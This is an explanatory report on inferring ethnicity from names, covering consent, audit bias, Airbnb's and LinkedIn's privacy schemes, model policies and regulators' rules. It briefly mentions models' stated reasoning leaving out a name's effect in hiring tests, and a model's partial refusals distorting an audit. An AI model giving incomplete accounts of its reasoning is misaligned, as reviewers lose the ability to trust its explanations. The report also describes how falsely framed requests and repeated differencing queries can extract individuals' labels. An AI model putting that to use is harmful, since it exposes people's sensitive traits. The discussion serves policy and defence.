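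*Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Airbnb keeps race labels separate from users' accounts. An outside partner looks at each name and photo and assigns a race. The partner returns the labels without the names or photos, and encryption prevents Airbnb from linking them to an account. Airbnb's analysts see only each guest's perceived race and how many of the guest's requests hosts accepted and rejected.

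Those numbers could still identify someone. If only one guest had one acceptance and two rejections, anyone who knew her booking history could find her row. Airbnb therefore combines or removes unusual records until at least *k* guests share each pair of numbers, which is called k-anonymity. But if all *k* guests had the label "Black", anyone who found her group would also learn her label. Airbnb therefore alters some labels so that each group contains at least *p* different ones. These steps increase the smallest change that Airbnb can reliably detect by up to 20%, which it can offset by using more data.

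Airbnb's first results came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests, according to Fortune (2022). In 2021, guests perceived to be Black booked successfully 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived to be White. The *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that the rates had risen to 94.8% and 96.2% by 2023, partly because Airbnb had let more guests book without a host's approval. The gap fell from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4, but booking attempts by guests perceived to be Black were still about 1.4 times as likely to fail as those by guests perceived to be White, down from about 1.5 times in 2021.

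Airbnb's experience shows that a company can tell people about a project like this and still get usable results. The opt-out's effect on those results is unclear because the update doesn't report how many people used it.

### Testing without telling anyone

When a lender asks for an applicant's race to check its own compliance, it must explain that answering is optional. A sample notice in the 2014 Code of Federal Regulations also states that neither the answer nor a refusal will affect the application. Regulation B requires no such notice when a lender uses BISG to estimate race from names and addresses it already has. Some Ally borrowers probably first learned that anyone had estimated their ethnicity when they received a letter about the settlement.

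Researchers who label voter files use public records and don't normally contact the voters. The Census Bureau also fills in characteristics that households leave blank on their forms (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Census Imputation Factsheet*, 2021).

### The case for asking first

The argument for individual consent has four premises:

1. Inferring someone's ethnicity creates sensitive information that they did not provide.
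2. The information may be wrong.
3. The inference can override the person's own description, or their decision not to give one.
4. People should be able to decide whether an organisation does this to them.

Basu and colleagues are concerned that a stored list of ethnicity labels would let someone target Airbnb users in large numbers. They accept that the labels add nothing new for someone targeting only a few users, who could look at their photos instead. Anyone who reads "Garcia" can also guess the person's ethnicity, and language models have made it easy to do this for a whole list of names. Deleting the labels therefore protects people less now if the names remain.

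The possibility of error is a good reason to test the method and let people correct mistakes, but a weaker reason for consent than it seems. If error were the main problem, organisations would need consent less as models improved. When models infer religious sect in Lebanon, organisations may need consent more as accuracy improves, because a correct label could put someone in more danger than a wrong one.

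The mortgage rules are the clearest case of overriding a person's choice. An applicant in a branch can tick "I do not wish to provide this information", but the lender must still record a race for her. The objection that a choice was overridden is weaker for a car-loan customer who was never asked, although she too might have preferred to keep her ethnicity private.

Most of the disagreement is about whether people should have the final decision on inferring their ethnicity. Someone can accept the rest of the argument and still think that finding discrimination matters more than individual control over the data. The in-person mortgage rule already reflects this priority.

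### What consent could cost

An audit can be biased when some people refuse to let their data be used. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 White applicants and 700 of 1,000 Black applicants, then asks them all for permission to use their race in an audit. Among White applicants, 60% agree, whether or not they were approved. Among Black applicants, 60% of those approved agree, but only 30% of those turned down do. The audit now covers 480 approvals among 600 White applicants, or 80%, and 420 approvals among 510 Black applicants, or 82%. The lender therefore seems to favour Black applicants slightly, although its actual approval rate for them was ten points lower.

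The bias comes from who refuses, not how many do. If 40% of every group had refused at random, the audit would still have found a gap of about ten points. RTI International, a research institute, makes the same point about studies that drop people whose race was not recorded. Asking for consent before the decision would help, but applicants who expect to be rejected may still be less willing to agree.

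Requiring consent also gives a lender that discriminates a way to avoid discovery. It could word the request so that few people agree, then argue that the sample is too small to prove anything. A regulator can prevent some of this by writing the request itself, as the CFPB does for mortgages. Using an opt-out instead of an opt-in also helps, because most people leave default settings alone. In its 2020 announcement, Airbnb said its default made it "effortless to take part".

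Another objection is that an audit makes no decision about any individual. Kennedy summarises a commentary in which RAND researchers argue that imputing missing race and ethnicity makes it easier to find and correct bias in healthcare algorithms. If the organisation keeps the imputed labels out of other decisions, the people in the data lose nothing and may benefit, but they usually can't check how the labels are used.

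Individual consent does not protect people from every harm. If a study concludes that borrowers of one ethnicity default more often, lenders may treat everyone in that group with more suspicion, including those who refused to take part.

### An audit, a mailing list and a chatbot

These objections are strongest for an aggregate audit, where notice with an opt-out seems a reasonable compromise. Its effect on a group's measured success rate is easy to calculate:

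error = share who opt out × (rate among those who stay − rate among those who leave)

If 2% of Airbnb guests perceived to be Black opted out, and their success rate would have been ten points lower than the others', the published success rate would be 0.2 points too high. That is small compared with a gap of 1.4 points. If 20% opted out, the error would be two points, more than the gap. Airbnb should therefore publish its overall opt-out rate. It can't properly break that rate down by perceived race, because that would mean labelling people who asked not to be labelled.

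Suppose a health plan uses names to decide which members get a letter in Spanish, as Medicare's language prediction allows. The case for consent is stronger here than in an audit, because the inference changes how the plan treats each person. Refusals would also do less harm, because members who refuse would get the ordinary letter and their refusal wouldn't bias a measurement. But many of the people the Spanish letters are meant for couldn't read a request for consent written only in English. The plan could avoid this problem by sending everyone a bilingual letter that asks which language they prefer.

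A letter that mentions a member's presumed ethnicity needs more care. A wrong guess could offend the member, and a correct one could reveal their ethnicity to anyone else who opens the letter.

Maria's chatbot is harder to fit into a consent process. She may have agreed to let it remember her name, but not to let it suggest Mexican recipes because of her name. The developer can't easily ask permission to infer her ethnicity, because nobody there decided to infer it and the model may do so in any conversation where her name appears. Yet the arguments for skipping consent in an audit don't apply either, since the inference isn't used to measure anything and it changes the menu she gets.

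A chatbot could disclose the inference, for example by explaining that it suggested enchiladas because of the user's name. But such explanations would be unreliable, because a model's stated reasoning can leave out the effect of a name, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. Asking the user what kind of food they like would be simpler.

### What is known about attitudes

Evidence on how people feel about having their ethnicity inferred is limited. *Collection of Race and Ethnicity Data for Use by Health Plans* (Haley, Dubay and colleagues, 2022), a report funded by the insurer Elevance Health, examines the related question of why people don't provide their ethnicity themselves. It draws on interviews with more than 50 experts, informal surveys and a meeting of 27 people from insurers, employers, community organisations and other groups.

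Participants in the meeting thought mistrust was a major obstacle. They said people from historically marginalised groups may fear discrimination, different treatment or being blamed for their poor health. They recommended explaining why the plan is collecting the data, working with trusted community organisations and keeping answers voluntary. Some people may also leave the question blank because none of the categories describes them.

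These are mostly professionals' views about patients, and they concern asking people their ethnicity rather than inferring it. Someone who leaves the question blank because they distrust an insurer might object even more to a guess, or they might not mind an estimate that is kept out of their file.

Haley and colleagues also report that one large insurer had complete race and ethnicity data for only a quarter of its commercial members. The data came mainly from medical records, laboratories, enrolment forms and immunisation registries, so the figure is not a response rate, and the insurer may never have asked many of the other members. Legal caution may also explain part of the gap. A legal review for the report found no state or federal law that stops employers and their health plans from collecting these data for purposes such as reducing disparities, but employers were often hesitant to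 collect them.

None of these figures shows whether people answer more often when an organisation tells them why it is asking. A health plan could test this by randomly sending members either the question alone or the question with a sentence about its purpose. A third version could warn that the plan will estimate the ethnicity of anyone who doesn't answer, which would show whether a warning like the one on the mortgage form makes people more or less likely to describe themselves.

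### Norms for researchers

The literature on the ethics of imputation is sparse, according to *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021), a report by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. The institute tried out its recommendations on a random 2% of American adults with credit records, estimating their race from postcode and age rather than names.

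The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2021), which funded the work, explains that the researchers checked for bias at three points. They checked the source data before imputing anything, looked for errors that each step of the imputation might introduce, and then considered whether the results were accurate enough for the intended use. If the remaining risk was too high, they were to stop. In the trial, the method undercounted Black and Asian people and overcounted Hispanic and White people, according to slides by Stern and Brown (2021), who also suggest asking at the outset whether the money would be better spent on collecting the data directly.

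Urban recommends community advisory boards with real power over the process. A board can consider harm to a whole group, which individual consent can't prevent, even when contacting everyone in the data is impractical. But it can't speak for every member of that group. Maria would have no say if Asian American representatives approved a method that labels people called Lee as Asian.

Research-ethics rules give more weight to the individual but allow exceptions. The Urban Institute's *Appendix D*, which sets out the principles of its ethics review board, requires researchers to tell subjects the purpose of a study, the types of data and how they will protect confidential information. It requires formal consent only for some research. US federal rules let an ethics board waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and would not harm the subjects'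 rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform subjects afterwards.

Whether consent is impracticable should depend on the study. Getting consent is plainly impracticable for a study of a million old tax returns, but much less so for a hospital that sees the same patients every year. Studies of public records such as voter files are often exempt from the federal consent rules. That exemption makes sense for reading a name on a public list, but inferring ethnicity from the name creates new information about the person.

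Guidance that the medical journal *JAMA* published in 2021 asks authors to state who determined participants' race and ethnicity, what source they used and why they collected the information. A study that inferred ethnicity from surnames therefore can't present its labels as self-reports. Such disclosure protects readers from being misled but doesn't inform the people in the study, most of whom will never see the article.

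Authors should report both the method they used to infer ethnicity and how accurate it is for their purpose. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, compared leading methods and found that none was best for every purpose. An author who estimates a gap in loan approvals, for example, should report how well the method recovers such gaps as well as how many people it labels correctly.

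### What a useful notice would contain

A person can't judge an inference without knowing its purpose, because the same label could be used for an audit or a marketing campaign. She also needs to know the inputs, since someone who took her husband's surname will see why the guess might be wrong. If the organisation stores a label, she needs to know where and for how long, because it can be reused. She needs the error rate to judge how seriously to take the guess, and a way to replace the guess with her own answer. The two existing notices include most of this, but neither includes an error rate.

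| Item | Mortgage form | Airbnb's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Checking fair treatment and housing needs | Measuring and reducing discrimination |
| Inputs | Appearance or surname | First name and profile photo |
| Stored label | Recorded by the lender | Not linked to the account |
| Error rate | None | None |
| Replacing the guess | Answer the question | Not offered, but users can opt out |

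The disclosure should give a separate error rate for each group, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate for Black or Asian people is high. It should list every group, because the organisation doesn't know for certain which one the reader belongs to. Where possible, the organisation should calculate these rates from data on its own customers or members, not on Florida voters.

A notice from Maria's health plan might read as follows, with invented figures:

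> We estimate members' ethnicity from their names and addresses to check whether all groups get the same quality of care. We keep the estimates for two years, separately from your medical record. Your doctor can't see them and they don't affect your cover. When we tested the method on members who had told us their ethnicity, it was right for 92% of White members, 90% of Hispanic members, 80% of Black members and 74% of Asian members. If you tell us your ethnicity, we will use your answer and delete the estimate. You can also ask us not to estimate it.

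An American car lender could use most of this wording but would need legal advice on the invitation to reply, because it is normally allowed to ask about race only when testing its own compliance. Airbnb would have to leave out the invitation because it is trying to measure how hosts see a guest. A chatbot developer has no stored estimate to describe, but it could publish how often changing a user's name changes the chatbot's answers, and on which subjects.

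## Rules for models and the organisations that deploy them

Notifying people that an organisation is estimating their ethnicity doesn't limit what it does with the estimate. Limits can come from the model, the developer's terms of use, the system that a bank or employer builds around the model, or a regulator. A regulator can ask what a company did with thousands of answers, while a model usually has access to only one conversation.

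### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. The rules that users and developers can't override now put more emphasis on preventing models from exposing private information or breaking the law.

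For silent inference, the most relevant addition to OpenAI's Model Spec is a section on context, which covers what a model knows from memory, files or earlier conversations. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article in the German trade publication KIberblick, summarises the section. A model should distinguish between what a user said and what the model inferred, and shouldn't use information merely because it has it. If something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. Maria told her chatbot her name, but a Mexican background would be an inference. Under these rules, the chatbot should ask what food she likes or suggest dishes without assuming a culture.

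The Model Spec also requires models to answer questions about their use of context fully and correctly. KIberblick suggests testing this by asking a model why it personalised an answer. This is a weak way to detect the influence of a name, because the model's explanation can leave it out, as Claude 4 Sonnet's did in the hiring tests. Comparing the model's answers under different names is more reliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

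Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It includes privacy and equal treatment among the values Claude should weigh, and tells Claude not to help a business discriminate illegally against its users. For doubtful requests, it suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for all of them. Claude may then answer if the possible harm is small, even if many of the senders have bad motives, but should refuse if the harm would be severe, even if hardly any of them do.

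An earlier edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025), shows how hard it is to apply general rules to a list of names. Under its rules, models must not respond to requests for sensitive information about people, but they may transform text that the user supplies, including by classifying it. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and gets back a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. Adding a column for ethnicity could count either as classifying the names or as adding sensitive information that wasn't in the directory, which the same rule forbids.

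### Four requests for the same labels

Suppose four people each give a model a list of names and ask for the likely ethnicity or nationality of everyone on it. A bank's compliance analyst wants to compare approval rates. A historian wants to know which men called Law and Hay in an old census were probably Chinese. A landlord wants to know which of his 12 rental applicants are probably immigrants. The fourth person lists 3,000 residents of his town and wants to find the ones who seem foreign and report them to the immigration authorities.

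| Request | Always refuse | Always answer | Answer by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity audit | Refused | Answered | Answered |
| Historian's question | Refused | Answered | Answered |
| Tenant screening | Refused | Answered | Refused if he admits the purpose |
| Reporting residents | Refused | Answered | Refused if he admits the purpose |

If a model always refuses, the American bank loses fairly little because it can use BISG instead. The historian loses more, since most countries and periods have no table of names by ethnicity. But refusing every name avoids the bias that refusing only some can introduce into an audit. Claude Haiku's partial refusals, for example, distorted the measured age gap between White and Black voters.

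A model's refusal barely hinders a landlord who wants 12 names labelled, because he can read them himself. It matters much more when someone wants to label 3,000 residents, which would take days by hand. Answering would also do more harm in that case, because names are a poor guide to citizenship and many of the people reported would be citizens or legal residents.

A model that always answers is useful to the bank and the historian, and honest users never have to explain themselves. This is surely the right policy for general questions, such as where the surname Xiong comes from, since any dictionary of surnames has the answer. But the model would also label the 3,000 residents for someone who had just given a harmful reason for wanting the list.

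Answering by purpose gives the best results in the table, at least when people are honest. OpenAI's 2025 rules worked roughly this way. A model had to refuse if a user revealed an illicit aim, even if it would have given the same information in another context. If the aim was unclear, the model normally had to assume good intentions, and it could never ask about the user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. In one example, a user requests an advertisement for a flatmate that excludes White people, and the model writes the advertisement without the exclusion.

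Purpose-based answering also requires a model to judge its users' aims, and developers disagree about how far that judgement should go. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to follow based on their own view of what is good for society. The landlord's request requires little judgement of that kind, because housing discrimination is illegal. A journalist who wants to label a political campaign's donors by religion is a harder case, because the result could reveal discrimination or expose individual donors.

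### Faking a purpose

The landlord can leave out his reason and send only a list of names and a request for labels, the same contents as Dasanaike's prompts. Or he can call the task a fair-housing audit, which the model can't verify. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that a model will sometimes provide information under one framing that it would refuse under another. It considered this misuse by people that its usage policies should address, because models can't withhold everything that might have a bad use.

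Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a model to infer ethnicity, nationality or religion from names. Ten of them intend harm, and eight of the ten hide it. If the model refuses only people who reveal a harmful purpose, it stops two of the ten and turns away no honest users. If it refuses everyone, it stops all ten but also turns away 990 others. Refusing everyone seems excessive if the eight are landlords with a dozen applicants each, but it may be justified if one of them is compiling a list of a persecuted religious minority. A model could therefore be stricter about inferring religious sect in a country with sectarian violence than about classifying surnames in a census from 1900.

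Users can lie about their purpose more easily than they can disguise the kind of answer they need. An auditor needs approval rates for groups, while someone who wants to target people needs a label for each person. A model could therefore calculate the group rates and decline to label individuals. A landlord posing as an auditor would gain little from learning only that about four of his 12 applicants were probably immigrants.

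Users can get around this too. Someone could submit a list of 100 names, then submit it again without Maria Lee. If the estimated number of Asian people falls from 41.30 to 40.86, her estimated probability of being Asian is 0.44. A chatbot without access to the first request can't detect this. Preventing it requires a system that refuses requests about small groups, limits repeated queries and keeps a log.

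A refusal by an online model doesn't stop someone from using another tool. Small models can learn to label names from about a thousand of a larger model's answers and then run on a laptop, and BISG doesn't need a language model at all. Refusals mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to set up an alternative, which probably includes many landlords but not governments or data brokers.

### What the terms of use cover

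A developer's terms bind the customer even if the model will produce output that the terms prohibit. The main developers differ on whether their rules about inferring race cover inference from names or only from biometric data.

| Developer | Inferring race from biometric data | Inferring ethnicity from names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned | Apparently banned, though OpenAI can approve exceptions |
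| Anthropic | Banned | No specific ban, but rules on discrimination, privacy and surveillance apply |
| Google | No specific ban, but users must obey the law | The same |
| Meta, for its Llama models | Banned without the legal right to do it | The same |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, have the broadest wording. They forbid classifying individuals by "personal traits, or biometric data", and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. Read literally, this covers the bank's audit as well as the landlord's screening, because both start by classifying individuals. OpenAI may approve exceptions for particular partners, depending on the use and the safeguards. A bank would probably have to ask for one or use BISG instead.

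Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using its models to infer people's race from their biometric data, but has no equivalent rule for names. Name-based inference can still break its rules against discriminating by race, national origin, religion or caste, or against compiling personal information to harass or surveil people. The landlord and the man reporting residents would probably break these rules, but the bank probably wouldn't. The section on surveillance explicitly allows aggregated or anonymised analysis.

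Anthropic has also published stricter guidance for agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. *Using agents according to our usage policy*, in a copy archived in December 2025, prohibits customers from using agents to compile personal information into profiles based on protected attributes. That would cover an agent that collected names from the web and sorted them by likely ethnicity.

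Google relies on more general rules. An earlier version of its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* barred tracking people without their consent and generating content with unfair effects related to protected characteristics. The current version (2024) begins with a ban on illegal activities. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite simplified the language without adding policies or changing enforcement. Whether users may infer ethnicity from names therefore depends mostly on their local law.

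Under Meta's terms for Llama, its family of downloadable models, users may not infer demographic or other sensitive information about individuals unless the law gives them the right to do so. An American lender could therefore use Llama for a lawful audit, while a British recruiter would first need to meet a condition in Article 9 of the UK GDPR.

There is a practical argument for banning guesses of race from faces but not from names, even though the two are about equally accurate. Few organisations need to infer race from faces to detect discrimination (Airbnb is an exception), so a ban hinders few of them. A similar ban for names would stop lenders and health researchers from using language models for work they have done with surname tables for years.

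The models' behaviour doesn't match these terms well. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to label about half of the voters in one study, although Anthropic has no specific rule against it. GPT-4o, whose developer has the broadest ban, answered most of Dasanaike's standard prompts. A customer can't tell from a model's answer whether the use is allowed.

#### Human review

OpenAI also forbids automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment, credit and migration without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a model's recommendation on a rental application before anyone acts on it, and that person must have the authority to change it. The applicant must also be told that the decision involved AI.

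Human reviewers are much more likely to notice when a model mentions an applicant's nationality than when it infers nationality without saying so, because a reviewer who reads one application at a time never sees the score it would have received under another name. Anthropic lets customers skip human review of certain decisions that are wholly favourable, such as paying an insurance claim. If a model approved claims without this review, and did so more readily for people with English names, reviewers would see only the claims it hadn't approved. They might correct some unfair refusals, but they couldn't see the pattern unless someone also analysed the approvals.

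#### What a developer can enforce

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page says the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor use and can suspend accounts, which gives companies whose products rely on these models a strong reason to follow the terms. But a model developer sees the names and labels, not what the customer does with them afterwards, so it may be unable to tell an audit from a list of targets.

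Developers also restrict what customers do with a model's output. OpenAI forbids using its models' output to train models intended as substitutes for its own, and Anthropic forbids using Claude's to train any AI model without permission. A hospital would need Anthropic's permission to train a small model on Claude's labels, even if it did so to keep patients' names on its own computers. In this case the rule, which isn't meant to protect privacy, discourages the more private design.

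Licences for downloadable models can apply to later versions made by other people. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers both Google's health models and models derived from them, and restricts tracking people and harming them because of protected characteristics. Google could sue a hospital for breaking this licence, but it would first have to find out about the breach, and it can't monitor a model that runs on the hospital's own computers.

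### Keeping measurement away from decisions

The organisation that deploys a model controls what happens to its output, so it can do the most to keep an audit from affecting individuals. A car lender, for example, could give its audit team the borrowers' names and addresses but no power over loans. The team would estimate each borrower's probability of belonging to each group and store the results under a random number. The lending team's files would contain the prices and credit histories but not the probabilities.

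A separate system holds the key that matches the two sets of records, and runs the regression. Analysts can query it for the average markup by group but can't see individual rows. It doesn't report on groups of fewer than, say, 100 people. It logs every query, and someone outside both teams checks the log. When the audit is over, the lender deletes the probabilities. It keeps the code, the version of the surname table and the results so it can repeat the calculation if a regulator asks.

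Storing probabilities instead of labels makes the estimates more accurate if the analyst uses a suitable method. Storing probabilities also protects privacy less than it seems to. A 44% probability of being Asian reveals little about Maria Lee, but a 97% probability reveals almost as much as a label, and good methods produce many probabilities that high. The lender therefore needs to restrict access to probabilities as strictly as it would to labels.

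These measures mainly guard against gradual misuse, such as a manager who finds old ethnicity labels in a database and adds them to a ranking model. They wouldn't stop a lender that wanted to discriminate, because it still has every borrower's name and address and could run BISG again in an afternoon. An outside auditor or regulator would need access to the log and the lending model to detect this.

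Separation also makes it harder to compensate people. In the Ally case, the agencies had to decide which borrowers to pay, and they couldn't do so from group averages. A lender that found a gap in its own markups could avoid the problem by refunding everyone who had paid more than a certain markup. This would cost more, since many White borrowers would get refunds too, but the lender wouldn't need to guess anyone's race.

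#### LinkedIn's encrypted estimates

LinkedIn has developed a stricter form of separation. In 2024 its engineers described a system for checking whether its algorithms work equally well for American members of different races. The system combines BISG estimates with a survey in which a small share of members stated their race. LinkedIn can use the survey to correct BISG for its members, who differ from the general population.

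The system uses secure two-party computation and differential privacy. In secure two-party computation, one party holds the race estimates and another holds the results of the algorithm being tested. They exchange encrypted data and calculate the group averages together without seeing each other's records. Differential privacy then adds random noise to the averages, so that nobody can work out a person's race by running the calculation with and without that person's data.

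The noise limits what the system can measure. An error of 20 people hardly matters in a group of 10,000, but it could hide a large disparity in a group of 200. Encryption also doesn't correct a bad estimate of race. LinkedIn's engineers gave examples of measurements but described technical problems to solve before the company could use the method more widely. The method is meant to measure disparities, and they didn't show that it had reduced any.

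#### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta went further and used estimates of race to change what people see. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice accused it of violating the Fair Housing Act by using algorithms that relied partly on race and other protected attributes to choose who saw housing advertisements. Meta settled, paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, and agreed to build a new system for delivering these advertisements. It introduced that system, called the Variance Reduction System, in January 2023.

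When an advertiser chooses an audience for a flat in Chicago, Meta's ordinary algorithm shows the advertisement to the people in that audience it predicts will respond, who may be disproportionately White. The new system uses BISG to estimate the racial mix of the whole audience and of the people who have seen the advertisement so far, adding random noise to protect privacy. If the two differ, it adjusts the advertisement's bids for space on people's screens, then measures again. According to Meta, the part that adjusts the bids receives only group totals, never an individual's estimated race.

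The settlement measures variance as the share of an advertisement's views that would have to go to different groups for the mix of views to match the mix of the audience. Suppose the audience is 60% White, 20% Black and 20% Hispanic, but the views are 75% White, 12% Black and 13% Hispanic. The variance is 15%, because 15% of the views would have to move from White users to the other groups. By the end of 2023, Meta had to bring the variance down to 10% or less for 81% of housing advertisements when measured by race, and for 91.7% when measured by sex. Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, reported that Meta met its early targets.

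Those results don't show that more Black and Hispanic people heard about housing, because the settlement counts views. Showing an advertisement to one person ten times counts as much as showing it to ten people. In 2025 Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system with real advertisements and found that it reduced variance. It also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

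Meta's system is hard to classify as either measurement or treatment, because it doesn't use anyone's individual label but estimates of race still affect who sees an advertisement. Someone who objects to racial balancing in lending would probably object to this too. The best reply is that the system corrects an imbalance that Meta's own algorithm created within the audience the advertiser chose.

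The agreement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. It doesn't require Meta to keep the system after that date, though the Fair Housing Act still applies to its advertisements.

### Colorado's test for insurers

Regulators can require companies to look for disparities, which developers' terms don't do. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use algorithms or outside data, such as a life insurance applicant's credit history or shopping habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected attributes. The law doesn't require insurers to ask customers their race, and life insurers generally don't, so they can't check for racial disparities without estimating customers' race.

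In September 2023, Colorado's Division of Insurance published a draft rule that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race and ethnicity from their names and addresses, using BIFSG. Insurers would then compare approval rates and premiums across groups, controlling for factors such as age and tobacco use. If approval rates differed by at least five percentage points, or premiums by at least 5%, and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have to find out which outside data contributed to it.

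Colorado had not adopted this test by October 2025, when it extended a separate rule on insurers' oversight of their algorithms from life insurance to car and health insurance. Under the oversight rule, insurers must document how they test for unfair discrimination, but they don't have to use BIFSG.

The draft's reasoning, like the CFPB's in the Ally case, is that an imperfect estimate is better than none when a company doesn't have customers' self-reported race. The strongest objection is that a fixed threshold treats the estimate as more exact than it is. Suppose the true gap in approval rates is seven points and an insurer gives each applicant the most probable label. If 15% of those labelled White and 25% of those labelled Black belong to the other group, the insurer will measure a gap of 4.2 points and pass. An overestimate could make another insurer fail even though its true gap is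 within the threshold.

Small insurers would also have too few applicants to measure approval rates precisely. If only 80 of an insurer's applicants are Black and it approves 80% of them, the margin of error for that rate is about nine points, even if the insurer knows everyone's race. A five-point gap would rarely be statistically significant. The division could let small insurers combine several years of data. It could also test BIFSG on Coloradans whose race is known and set the threshold to allow for its error.

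### New York City's rule for employers

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the software for bias within the year before an employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's guidance says that auditors may not use imputed or inferred demographic data for these tests.

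The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 40% of White candidates and 30% of Black candidates, the impact ratio for Black candidates is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although the employer might face a discrimination claim.

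The argument for excluding inferred data is that employers can ask applicants their race instead. Many American employers already do so on a voluntary form, and the ICO makes the same argument in Britain. Excluding inferred data also prevents auditors from choosing the inference method that gives the most favourable ratio, and gives employers no reason to start inferring applicants' race from their names.

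The strongest objection is that some applicants don't report their race or sex. The published summary must include the number of people whose race or sex is unknown, but the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. If rejected Black applicants are less likely to answer than successful ones, the software will look fairer than it is. An employer that collects little demographic information may also have too few answers for an audit. The city then allows it to use test data, which may not resemble its real applicants.

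Enforcement has been a bigger problem than the choice of data. In a 2024 study, researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have used software that the law covers, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

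The city could make missing answers less of a problem without allowing inference. It could require auditors to publish how many selected and rejected applicants left the question about race blank. If 20% of those selected and 50% of those rejected didn't answer, readers would know that the impact ratios might be badly wrong. The city could then require a follow-up survey of rejected applicants before the employer relied on the audit.
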